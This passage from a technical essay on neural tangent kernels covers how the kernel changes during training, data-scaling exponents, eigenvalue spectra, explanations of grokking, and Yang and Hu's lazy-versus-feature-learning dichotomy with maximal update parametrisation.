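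A longer version of the work, *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), puts the end of the fast period at roughly 100 to 500 steps for ResNet-20. In one run in the shorter paper, however, the kernel kept changing throughout, with no clear boundary between a fast and a slow period.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) had already questioned whether there is a boundary at all. They extracted the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the full training set, and plotted its test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The error stayed almost constant for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, while the network itself behaved much like its initial linear approximation. It then fell along a straight line until the experiment ended at epoch 32.

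A straight line on such a plot can look like a sudden slowdown on linear axes. If a kernel's error falls as t^(−0.3), it drops by 19 per cent between epochs 1 and 2 but by only 1 per cent between epochs 30 and 31. The claim that "the kernel changes early and then stabilises" therefore depends partly on whether time is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. I do not think this settles the disagreement, because Vyas and colleagues measured how well the kernel predicts, whereas the velocity measures how far it moves. They also used squared error, two classes and the scaling under which infinitely wide networks are lazy.

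### How error falls with more data

Vyas and colleagues also compared real networks with their kernels as the training set grew. The main task was telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. For each model, the test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is now the number of training images. A larger β means the error falls faster as training images are added. The last column below is calculated from β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

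| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real convolutional network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network's own initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | about 840 times |
| Kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,300 times |

Vyas and colleagues argue that these slopes are more informative than a gap at one dataset size. Suppose that with 1,000 images a kernel has an error rate of 10 per cent and the network 12 per cent. At the slopes in the first two rows, the network overtakes the kernel at about 7,000 images. With a million images, the network's error rate is 1.4 per cent and the kernel's is 2.3 per cent. The ratio of the kernel's error rate to the network's keeps growing with more data as long as the power laws hold, whereas a gap at a single size can change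 sign with slightly more data or a different learning rate.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that a wide residual network and its kernel had similar learning curves on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 examples. An experiment that stopped there would have given little reason to think that changes in the kernel mattered.

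The difference in slope was fairly robust. Changing the width to 16 or 1,024 channels, or raising the learning rate threefold or lowering it tenfold, gave network exponents between 0.262 and 0.333, all above the infinite-width kernel's 0.213. Under the scaling that Vyas and colleagues used, a wide enough network must behave like that kernel, so extra width should eventually make the network worse. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as they widened it and then rose towards the kernel's. However, they claim only that such settings exist, and both of their image tasks had two classes.

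The last two rows of the table are easy to misread, because a kernel taken from a trained network already contains information about the task. It therefore predicts well from few examples and has less to gain from more. The kernel from 64,000 images was better than the one from 16,000, even though its slope was slightly lower. A network's final kernel, fitted to the same n images the network was trained on, closely matches the network at every n, much as Atanasov and colleagues found under silent alignment. But when fitted to just 500 images, the final kernel kept improving as its network was trained on more data, up to about a million images. A moderate amount of data is therefore not enough to produce a kernel that can then stay fixed.

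### The same eigenvalues do not mean the same kernel

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) tracked the kernel's eigenvalues rather than a distance. They trained the same two-layer network, with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, in four ways on 2,000 artificial examples.

With full-batch gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the distribution of eigenvalues barely changed, and the test errors were 0.364 and 0.369 respectively. Raising the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent to 22 made one eigenvalue separate from the rest. Its eigenvector aligned with the labels, and the test error fell to 0.238. Adam produced many large eigenvalues and a test error of 0.211. The loss, data and initial weights were the same in all four runs, so the optimiser and learning rate alone determined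 whether the distribution changed.

A small convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes followed the same order. Its spectrum hardly changed under gradient descent, which reached 79 per cent test accuracy. It gained more large eigenvalues under stochastic gradient descent, which reached 84 per cent, and more still under Adam, which reached 86.4 per cent.

An unchanged spectrum, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of lazy training, is weak evidence of it. The linearised version of their two-layer network had an error of 0.319, noticeably lower than the error in either run with an unchanged spectrum. Their theorem covers only the bulk of the eigenvalues and, as they note, does not rule out a few outliers.

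Moreover, eigenvalues alone don't show which patterns they belong to. In the example with two similar houses, suppose training changed K(x₁, x₂) from 0.45 to −0.45. The eigenvalues would still be 1 and 0.1, although the kernel distance would be 0.80. But the difference component would now have the eigenvalue 1 and the shared component 0.1, so the network would correct differences ten times as fast as shared errors.

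The same problem affects summaries computed from eigenvalues. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) tracked the kernel's trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and its effective rank, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues that matter. In fully connected networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, the trace grew throughout training and the effective rank fell during much of it. A change in either number shows that the kernel has changed, but the kernel can also change while both stay constant.

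The paper also gives a newer measurement of how width slows the kernel's change. On small training sets, making a network ten times wider cut the trace's relative growth by a factor of five or six. The growth began to decline at a width of about 500 for images of digits and clothing and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. These thresholds can't be assumed to hold for large models. In a separate experiment with small networks, Nikolaou and colleagues found that more data made the trace grow faster relative to the fall in training loss.

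### What an average distance can hide

The kernel distance detects rotated eigenvectors, but large eigenvalues dominate it. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, and training raises the smaller one to 0.01. The kernel distance is about 0.00004, and the trace rises by less than 1 per cent. Yet the time needed to remove 90 per cent of the error in the slower component falls from about 2,300 to 230 time units, because a given residual now changes that component ten times as fast.

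Slow components can strongly affect predictions. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes a bound on the test error of wide two-layer networks that grows with the sum of (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ, where vᵢ · y is the amount of component i in the labels and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. If one component's (vᵢ · y)² is a hundredth of another's and its eigenvalue is a thousandth of the other's, it contributes ten times as much to the sum.

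The kernel distance can be small even when the kernel changes along a leading direction. In the linear network with 30 whitened input directions, the target direction's eigenvalue doubles relative to the others, but the kernel distance is only 0.015. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found a similarly concentrated change in a real classifier. The kernel of LeNet, a small convolutional network, rotated mostly along a single functional axis on two CIFAR-10 classes, and the relative alignments of the other components changed little.

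*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) is one of the few newer studies that measure the small eigenvalues directly. It trained a five-layer fully connected network of width 512 on all of CIFAR-10. The squared label strength of each component followed a power law in its eigenvalue, most clearly among the small eigenvalues, and a similar law held for a convolutional network. This relation persisted through training even though the kernel could change, so the labels and the kernel can stay regularly related even when the function-space rule is not fixed.

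*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked a vision transformer, an attention-based image model, for 800 epochs and reported that its kernel stabilised within 50 to 200 epochs. The measurement used only ten training points. A ten-by-ten matrix has at most ten components, so it cannot show whether the kernel was still changing along finer distinctions between thousands of images. People use small samples because the full kernel is so large. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten outputs, it would have 250 billion entries.

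A large kernel distance also does not guarantee that the network learned anything useful. Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with shuffled ones, and the amount of kernel change did not distinguish the two. On an artificial task, the kernel change did differ at first, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and left the test error largely unaffected. The distance measures how much the function-space rule has changed, but finding out whether the change helped requires test data.

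## Modular arithmetic, where generalisation arrives late

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 makes 3 modulo 97. A network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs and has to predict the answers for the rest. Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) found that on tasks like this, a network could fit all its training examples early but fail on held-out ones until much later, which they called grokking. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40 per cent of the pairs. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within a million steps, while accuracy on the other pairs was still close to chance. The network needed about ten times as many steps to get those right, although the objective and the data never changed.

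### Fitting first with the wrong kernel

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network that generalises late starts out lazy. In their account, it first fits the training data much as kernel regression with its initial kernel would, and it predicts badly on new data because that kernel does not suit the task. Later its features change and it finds a solution that generalises.

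Their simplest example is a regression task with the target ½(β·x)², where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction. Each hidden unit computes h = w·x and outputs h + (ε/2)h². The network averages these outputs and multiplies the result by α. Plain gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay, trains only the weights w.

The initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions of x and 2ε²/D² for most quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 1, these are 0.01 and 0.0002, so the network learns linear functions 50 times as fast. It therefore fits the training examples largely with linear functions at first, and the test loss rises because the target has no linear component. The test loss falls only when the hidden weights align with β and the network's linear component shrinks.

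Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay before generalisation by raising the output scale α, which makes a network lazier. At small α there was no delay, and at very large α the test loss stayed high because the features hardly changed. Lowering ε, which makes the initial kernel less suited to the target, also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss. Their explanation is that bad initial features force the network to learn good ones.

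Grokking also depended on the amount of data. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. Regression with the initial kernel needs on the order of D² examples for this task, while a network that learns features can generalise with closer to D. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between these two amounts.

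One experiment varied only the match between kernel and task by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. The network generalised immediately on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, late on the 70th and never on the 100th.

Changing α also controlled the delay on handwritten digits, on modular addition and in a student network copying a teacher. The student–teacher result is weaker than it looks, because accuracy there depends on the threshold for how close an answer must be to count as correct. Kumar and colleagues show that some thresholds produce apparent grokking even when training and test losses fall together.

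### What a small residual can still do

In one modular addition run without weight decay, the network classified every training pair correctly after about 2,000 epochs and generalised after 3,000 to 4,000. At 2,000 epochs the training loss was still about 0.06, and it kept falling. Accuracy doesn't reflect the remaining loss, because a classification is correct whenever the correct output is the largest. Training was therefore still pushing the weights to change, though much less than at the start.

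If the kernel is fixed and there is no weight decay, fitting the remaining residuals r will still change the output on a held-out input x by −K(x, X) K⁻¹ r, as in kernel regression. This change can be large when the residuals lie along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues. If K(x, x) = 1, a residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.0001 can change the output on x by up to 100 times the residual's size.

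So held-out predictions can change late in training even under a fixed kernel. But a fixed kernel also determines the solution that training reaches, and in the polynomial task that solution has a high test loss. The improvement in that task therefore had to come from a change in the kernel. As the kernel changed, the same small training error began to affect the held-out outputs differently.

### Weight decay keeps some error alive

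Many grokking experiments also use weight decay, which makes the objective L(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ‖², where L is the loss on the data and μ is the decay rate. The second term has the same formula throughout training, but its relative influence grows. The gradient of L is usually much larger than the penalty's gradient at first, but it shrinks as the errors shrink, while the penalty keeps pulling every weight towards zero. Training converges where the two gradients cancel, which leaves some error on the data.

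Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, calculated how much. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, whose output scales as the square of its weights, weight decay pulls each output f towards zero at the rate 2μf. Suppose the kernel is fixed and a component has eigenvalue λ and target y. Its residual then settles at

r = −2μy / (λ + 2μ)

With μ = 0.005, the remaining error is 1 per cent of the target if λ = 1 and 50 per cent if λ = 0.01. Weight decay therefore leaves the largest relative errors in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

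In a real network, this error also changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow λ for a single pattern that the task needs. They assume that correcting the output along this pattern strengthens the kernel there, while weight decay weakens it. Once the residual has settled, both effects are proportional to μ, so the kernel changes over a time of order 1/μ, or 1/(ημ) steps at learning rate η. They tested this on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 networks, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. Among those that grokked, the time at which held-out accuracy began to rise scaled as 1/(ημ). Too much weight decay kept networks from generalising, or even from fitting the training data.

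I find the timing more convincing than the account of how much the kernel grows. The equations do not explain why the kernel is still weak along the task's patterns after the first fit. If the coupling between residual and kernel were constant from the start, λ² would rise during that fit to at least twice the value at which it later settles, and then fall. When Pracher and colleagues fitted the theory to the boundary between networks that grokked and those that did not, the fitted λ grew by only 0.03 per cent before generalisation. They treat these fitted values as effective quantities, not measurements of the kernel.

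### A sharp change from large initial weights

Lyu and colleagues proved that large initial weights and a small weight decay μ can produce the delay. They study networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, set the initial output to zero, and multiply the initial weights by a large factor A. Until a time of about (ln A)/μ, the weights shrink but keep nearly the same direction, and the network behaves like a predictor based on its initial kernel. Soon afterwards it moves towards a solution with small weights or, in classification, a large margin between the classes.

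For A = 100 and μ = 0.0001, the transition comes at about t = 46,000. Halving μ or squaring A doubles this time. As A grows, the transition becomes shorter relative to the time before it.

The function-space rule changes even before the transition, because weight decay shrinks the kernel. In a two-layer network without biases and with A = 100, the kernel shrinks by a factor of about 10,000, although its eigenvectors hardly change.

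*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the slow phase as a drift among parameter settings that all fit the training data. During this drift, the model's outputs on the training data stay almost the same while its outputs on other inputs change.

Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task on which the early kernel solution generalises and the later one does not. Test accuracy reached 100 per cent and then dropped suddenly, which they call misgrokking. They also found that their modular addition network eventually generalised without weight decay, but gradually. So weight decay is not necessary for late generalisation, though it can make the change sudden.

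### Does the size of the weights explain the delay?

Earlier explanations focused on the norm of the weights, which measures their overall size. Ziming Liu and collaborators suggested that networks generalise best within a narrow range of norms, and that networks initialised with large weights take a long time to reach it. Vikrant Varma and collaborators suggested that a generalising solution achieves the same loss with smaller weights than a memorising one, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it.

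Kumar and colleagues found counterexamples showing that neither explanation holds in general. In their polynomial and modular addition experiments without weight decay, the weight norm increased while the network grokked. They argue that large initial weights matter because such weights make a network lazy. On handwritten digits, they removed the delay by lowering α without changing the initial norm. Lyu and colleagues add that many ReLU networks can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so limits on what a network can represent cannot explain why one range of norms is special.

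The norm may still determine the timing when there is weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after generalisation. Transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97 had a norm of about 9,600 when they memorised the training data and took another 3,320 steps to generalise. For addition, the norm was about 3,900 and the delay was 960 steps. But any quantity that shrinks exponentially, as the weights do in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, takes a time proportional to such a logarithm to reach a threshold. The law therefore cannot show whether the delay depends on the norm itself or on the change of regime that accompanies it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal role of the norm as unclear.

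Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, ask instead which of several solutions that fit the data is statistically preferred. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings have almost the same loss. If two solutions have the same training loss on n examples, the one whose coefficient is lower by 5 has roughly n⁵ times the Bayesian probability of the other. In their experiments on modular addition, estimates of the coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation.

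Cullen and colleagues say that when a network moves from one solution to another depends on the optimisation dynamics, which their account does not cover. Their account is therefore compatible with a transition from lazy to feature learning, but it does not explain why generalisation is delayed.

### Evidence that the kernel changed

Late generalisation can also happen with a completely fixed kernel, as in the linear model f(u, v) = w₁u + w₂v. In this example, the model is trained on (1, 0) with target 1 and a weight decay of 0.01, the held-out example is (0, 1) with target 0, and w₂ starts at 10. The model fits the training example to within about 1 per cent in a few units of time. Its output on that example doesn't depend on w₂, so only weight decay changes w₂, and the held-out error takes 460 units of time to fall from 10 to 0.1.

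Pracher and colleagues cite similar results for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) and note that the delay in such models can also scale as 1/(ημ). The timing therefore does not show whether a network is learning features or changing slowly under a fixed kernel. Finding out requires measuring the kernel after the network has fitted its training data.

They did this for a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 97. They averaged the kernel over pairs with the same answer and removed its overall size. Periodic patterns suited to the task grew stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already flat for much of that time. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, found a similar change modulo 17 in a single run. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent after about 400 steps and test accuracy reached 90 per cent after about 10,500, and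 the output gradients rotated substantially in between.

Pracher and colleagues also tested whether changing the kernel early would shorten the delay. They trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair with the same initial weights and data. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a previously trained network, and after that both had the same objective. The networks given the penalty took an average of about 13,500 updates to reach 50 per cent held-out accuracy, compared with 20,200 for the others. This is better causal evidence than a correlation, but the trained network's kernel contains information about the task, so copying it may have helped in ways the single-pattern theory does not describe.

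### Why transformers are a harder case

Kumar and colleagues also controlled the delay by changing α in a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. With α = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They interpret this as weight decay pushing the network out of the lazy regime and a larger α keeping it in.

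*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) argues that α is a poor control for laziness in this setting. Dividing the learning rate by α², the usual correction, works for gradient descent on squared error. AdamW already adjusts for the size of the gradients, so the division makes its steps smaller. Standard software also multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the division weakens the decay too. Under this scaling, going from α = 0.5 to α = 1.4 would reduce both the step size and the decay by a factor of about eight, and either change can delay generalisation.

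Singh and colleagues found that a larger α lengthened the delay when they applied the scaling, but made the network generalise sooner when they kept the learning rate constant. They also found that the activations just before the output changed substantially throughout training, including while the network was fitting its training data. They did not measure the tangent kernel, but one would not expect such changes during a long lazy phase.

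Kumar and colleagues had themselves found that the transformer stopped following its linearised model early in training and still grokked. They conclude that a transition from lazy to feature learning is sufficient for late generalisation but not necessary. The objections based on transformers do not apply to their experiments on two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent and squared error, where the evidence for the transition is much stronger.

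## An infinitely wide network that still learns features

The feature-learning networks described so far all had finite width. Whether an infinitely wide network becomes lazy or learns features depends on how its weights and learning rate scale with width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which scalings lead to a fixed kernel and which allow feature learning.

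### Dividing by n instead of its square root

The simplest lazy network above had one hidden layer of n units, with output weights vᵢ of +1 or −1 at random, and its output was a sum divided by √n. Dividing by n instead gives

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

As before, only the weights wᵢ are trained.

1. The sum has random signs and a typical size of √n, so the output starts at about 1/√n. In the infinite limit it starts at zero on every input.
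2. If each weight wᵢ moves by a small amount δᵢ, the output changes by (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ σ′(wᵢx) x δᵢ. This is an average over the units, and gradient descent moves the units by broadly similar amounts. To change the output by order 1, each weight therefore has to move by order 1.
3. The output's derivative with respect to a single weight is of order 1/n, so at an ordinary learning rate this would take a time of order n. Multiplying the learning rate by n makes the speed independent of width.

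With the larger learning rate included, the kernel at the start of training is (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx) σ′(wᵢx′) x x′, the same as in the lazy network. But at width 10,000, fitting the data moves each weight by about 0.01 in the lazy network and by about 1 in this one, and the movement here stays about 1 at larger widths. In the lazy network, the changes to the kernel's terms were small and mostly cancelled because they had random signs. Here the first-order changes still cancel, but the second-order changes are no longer small, and they add up because they contain vᵢ² = 1. The kernel therefore changes by an amount that does not shrink with width.

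Several groups had already studied this scaling for networks with one hidden layer, where it is known as the mean-field limit. A linear version, in which both layers train, can be solved exactly. Let f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢx, with every uᵢ and vᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Yang and Hu showed that as n grows, this network trains exactly like one with just two hidden units and a particular non-random start. For very small steps, their equations imply that the slope s of the function follows

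ds/dt = 2√(1 + s²) (y − s)

where y is the target slope and the training input is x = 1. The kernel factor 2√(1 + s²) starts at 2. It ends at 2.83 if the target is 1 and at 6.32 if the target is 3, even though the network is infinitely wide. With 1/√n in place of 1/n, it would stay at 2 for both targets.

### A fixed kernel or learned features

Yang and Hu considered a family of scalings for networks of width n with any number of hidden layers. In each layer, the trainable weights are multiplied by n^(−a) and start with a standard deviation of n^(−b), where a and b can differ between layers. The learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). A scaling is stable if, as n grows, the hidden activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the outputs diverge during training. It is trivial if training does not change the function in the infinite-width limit.

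Their main theorem, the dynamical dichotomy, is that every stable, non-trivial scaling either follows a fixed kernel in the infinite limit or learns features, and never both. The values of a, b and c determine an exponent r, and training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by order n^(−r). In a stable scaling, r cannot be negative. The network learns features if r is zero and follows a fixed kernel if r is positive. The lazy scaling from the earlier sections has r = ½.

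They define a scaling as admitting feature learning if training changes the last hidden layer's activations on some input by an amount that does not vanish as n grows. The change only has to occur for some choice of data, loss and number of steps, so the definition does not guarantee that the network learns useful features on a given task.

The activations could in principle change without affecting how similar the network makes any two inputs, as when every point in a cloud rotates together. To check for this, Yang and Hu used the feature kernel

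F(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i in the last hidden layer. Up to a constant, F is also the output weights' contribution to the tangent kernel, because the output's derivative with respect to an output weight is proportional to that unit's activation. They proved that a stable, non-trivial scaling admits feature learning exactly when F can change.

A fixed kernel is defined by how the outputs change and feature learning by how the activations change, so the theorem does more than restate a definition. A linear network can have both a fixed kernel and feature learning. If we train only the uᵢ in the linear example above, each uᵢ moves by order 1, but the kernel factor, (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ², never changes. Yang and Hu exclude such cases by assuming that the nonlinearity is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. The function-space rule stays fixed whenever the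 kernel does, even if the activations move.

They also describe the dichotomy informally as whether the current function is enough to predict the next one. Under a fixed kernel it is, but under feature learning, two infinitely wide ReLU networks can both output zero on every input and still respond differently to training on the same example. A training step changes the function of a newly initialised network, but a network trained at a huge learning rate until all its units are switched off has zero gradients and cannot learn. Networks A and B in the first section are an example of the same effect with four parameters.

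Infinitely wide lazy networks with different seeds still start from different random functions, but in a feature-learning limit, every seed starts from the zero function and follows the same path through training, even though the kernel changes. Agreement between very wide networks with different seeds is therefore no evidence that their kernels stayed fixed.

The theorem applies to a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity, so it does not cover effects such as the catapult effect, which takes more steps to appear in wider networks. It also gives little information about how lazy a given finite network is. If r = 0.1, the infinite network has a fixed kernel, but at width 10,000 the activations change by about 0.4, ignoring constants, and reducing this to 0.01 would take a width of 10²⁰. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes*, notes that behaviour changes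 smoothly with the scaling at finite width, and that the sharp division appears only in the infinite limit.

### Maximal update parametrisation

Most software initialises weights with the standard parametrisation, in which each hidden layer's weights have a variance of one over the number of inputs to the layer. Yang and Hu use a linear network with two hidden layers, f(x) = VWUx, to show why this becomes lazy. Let h = Ux be the first hidden layer. A training step of size ε on the middle matrix W changes the output by

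−ε ℓ′ ‖V‖² ‖h‖²

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss. At the start ‖V‖² is of order 1 and ‖h‖² is of order n, so the output blows up with width unless ε is at most of order 1/n. At that learning rate, each unit in the second hidden layer moves by only about n^(−1/2).

Dividing the output by a further √n solves this. The learning rate can then be of order 1, and the units in the second hidden layer move by order 1. The first hidden layer still barely moves, because the gradient that reaches it is too small. The remedy is to start with trainable weights √n times smaller in that layer and multiply them by √n when computing the layer's output. This leaves the initial activations unchanged but makes a training step move them n times as far.

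The result is the maximal update parametrisation, or muP. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field limit. Yang and Hu proved that muP is the only stable scaling in their family in which every layer's updates still affect the network at infinite width and the initial output weights contribute to learning. Other feature-learning scalings leave some layers effectively frozen.

They tested the predicted learning rates on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The largest usable learning rate fell as one over the width under the standard parametrisation and stayed constant under muP. (This is why muP is also useful for carrying settings from small models to large ones.)

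### Word embeddings and few-shot learning

To find out what a fixed kernel loses, Yang and Hu chose two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, which trains a network on text so that its hidden-layer activations, called embeddings, are similar for similar words. They then tested the embeddings on analogies, such as "What is to a queen as a man is to a woman?"

The muP limit outperformed both the fixed-kernel limit and finite networks, though the finite networks approached its performance as they became wider. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) report in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that accuracy on the analogies was very close to zero for the fixed-kernel limit and significantly higher for muP. When Yang and Hu plotted the embeddings of American cities and states, the fixed-kernel embeddings looked random, while muP separated cities from states more clearly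 as the width increased.

This failure follows almost directly from the theorem, because the test uses only the hidden layer, which in the fixed-kernel limit is as random after training as before. The test confirms that the limit does not learn embeddings, but it cannot measure how much performance a fixed kernel would lose on a task that uses the network's output.

The second task, few-shot learning, is more informative about that. A network gets a few labelled characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and has to classify others. Before the test, a method called MAML trains the network on many similar small tasks. For each one, it adapts the weights to a few examples, measures the adapted network's error on new examples, and updates the original weights to reduce that error. The network keeps its output layer throughout, so this training can give it a better starting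 function even with a fixed kernel. The fixed-kernel limit still did far worse than the muP limit.

Both results come from linear networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu used these simple networks because the computation needed to find an exact muP limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps for most nonlinear networks. They compared more complicated limits with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, but only for a few training steps. The experiments show that infinitely wide networks can learn useful features, but they do not measure how much worse a modern deep network would perform if its kernel were frozen.

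### Transfer under a fixed kernel

Transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is then trained on another, can test whether selection pressure stays fixed. If a network with a fixed kernel K learns a function f₁ on the first task, training it to completion on the second gives the same kernel regression formula as for an untrained network, with f₁ in place of the random starting function. Because K is unchanged, an error on one input changes the network's outputs on other inputs exactly as it would have before the first task.

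The two neighbouring houses from the first section have K(x₁, x₁) = 4 and K(x₂, x₁) = 3. On the first task, the network learns that x₁ is worth 1 more than the local average and x₂ is worth 1 less. The second task is to predict a subsidy that goes to cheaper houses, with a target of −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂, but the network trains only on x₁. An untrained network that starts from zero predicts ¾ × (−1) = −0.75 for x₂. The pretrained network lowers its output for x₁ by 2, from +1 to −1, which lowers its output for x₂ by ¾ × 2 = 1.5, from −1 to −2.5. Pretraining therefore doubles the error on x₂, from 1.75 to 3.5.

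If the first task had also changed the kernel so that K(x₂, x₁) = −4, the network would have learned a feature that tells the two houses apart. Lowering the output for x₁ by 2 would then raise the output for x₂ by 2, from −1 to +1, which is correct. Besides the old answers, which a fixed kernel can also carry over, a changed kernel can carry over the distinction behind them.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Yang and Hu's results to argue that fixed-kernel models are poor models of real networks. According to the post, such models cannot do meaningful transfer learning, because they perform linear regression on a fixed set of functions, and earlier training only changes where the regression starts.

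A commenter, johnswentworth, replied that the starting point might matter a lot, because many functions usually fit the training data and the starting point can determine which one training reaches. He also doubted that individual units were the right place to look for features, since interpretability researchers often find them in combinations of units. Finally, he found it implausible that transfer should depend on a completely different mechanism, since fixed kernels seemed to predict the performance of real networks well on their original tasks.

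The post's author conceded the first point and revised the claim to say that a fixed kernel does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". For example, training on one task that involves eyes helps with another only if the eyes are related to the output in the same way in both. Reversing the sign of the target can turn a benefit into a harm, as in the house example. On the second point, the author agreed that a few combinations of units change appreciably, including the one that produces the change in the output, but argued that almost all others do not.

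On the third point, the author cited a study comparing trained networks with their own kernels. The kernels were less accurate by 0.5 per cent on handwritten digits, 13 per cent on CIFAR and 18 per cent on a subset of ImageNet. After this, johnswentworth moved moderately towards the author's view. He had also found a study of transfer with tangent kernels, but it computed the kernel after ordinary training on the first task, so it does not show that a kernel from initialisation can transfer.

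I think the revised claim is right, and the house example shows why the starting function matters. Yang and Hu make a stronger claim, that pretraining in the fixed-kernel limit is no better than random initialisation even if the whole network trains on the second task. But this applies when the old output layer is replaced, which discards the function the network learned and leaves only hidden layers that are no more useful than random ones. If the output layer stays, the starting function carries over, and so does the limited transfer that both sides of the exchange accepted.

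### Do features move in the lazy limit after all?

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that lazy networks learn features at the level of a whole layer rather than single units. As the layer gets wider, each unit's change shrinks to zero, but the length of the layer's total change does not, just as the weight vector of a lazy network still moves a distance of order 1. They also prove that the inner product of the activations on two inputs changes during training, even as the last hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

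This is consistent with the dichotomy because it uses a different definition. The inner product here is not divided by n. It starts at order n in a wide layer and changes by order 1, so its relative change is of order 1/n. The feature kernel F is divided by n, so it stays fixed in the limit. If a new output layer were then trained on a fixed set of examples, the similarities between inputs would be almost the same as before the first task.

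Their experiment does not closely resemble the lazy limit either. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The average distance was 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. In the lazy limit, this distance should level off as width grows, and the typical movement of a single unit should fall by a factor of about 1.7 between these two widths. But the typical movement rose from about 0.05 to 0.06, so something other than lazy training probably contributed to it.

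St-Arnaud and colleagues also say that Yang and Hu's theoretical results rely on networks without nonlinearities. The word experiment does, but the dichotomy theorem assumes a nonlinearity. They are right that the word experiment is an unusually hard case for a fixed kernel. Each word enters as a list of zeros with a single 1, and in a linear network with one hidden layer, the initial embeddings of different words are unrelated. With ReLU units and a second hidden layer, the embeddings would be correlated from the start. But their own formula gives every pair of different words the same correlation, about 0.32, so "king" would be no closer to "queen" than to "gravel", and training would not change that in the infinite limit.

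### Is the optimiser to blame?

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) accepts the dichotomy but denies that frozen features explain why fixed-kernel models perform poorly. He argues that an infinitely wide random network already contains every feature its hidden layers could have learned, so the output layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. He proves that changing the output weights can reproduce any change in the distribution of features.

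The proof shows that a frozen network can represent the same functions, but not that it learns them at the same rate. The kernel averages over the hidden units, so a rare feature contributes very little to it. If only a millionth of the units respond to a pattern, and the others don't help, learning the pattern takes about a million times longer than if all of them responded to it. Feature learning can speed this up by making more units respond to the pattern. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about units that detect cars, which surely exist somewhere in a large enough random network but are probably too rare to affect its kernel. Sernau adds an informal argument that gradient descent on the output weights stops only when no such improvement is left. This argument covers where training can end, but not how long it takes or which of many possible solutions it finds.

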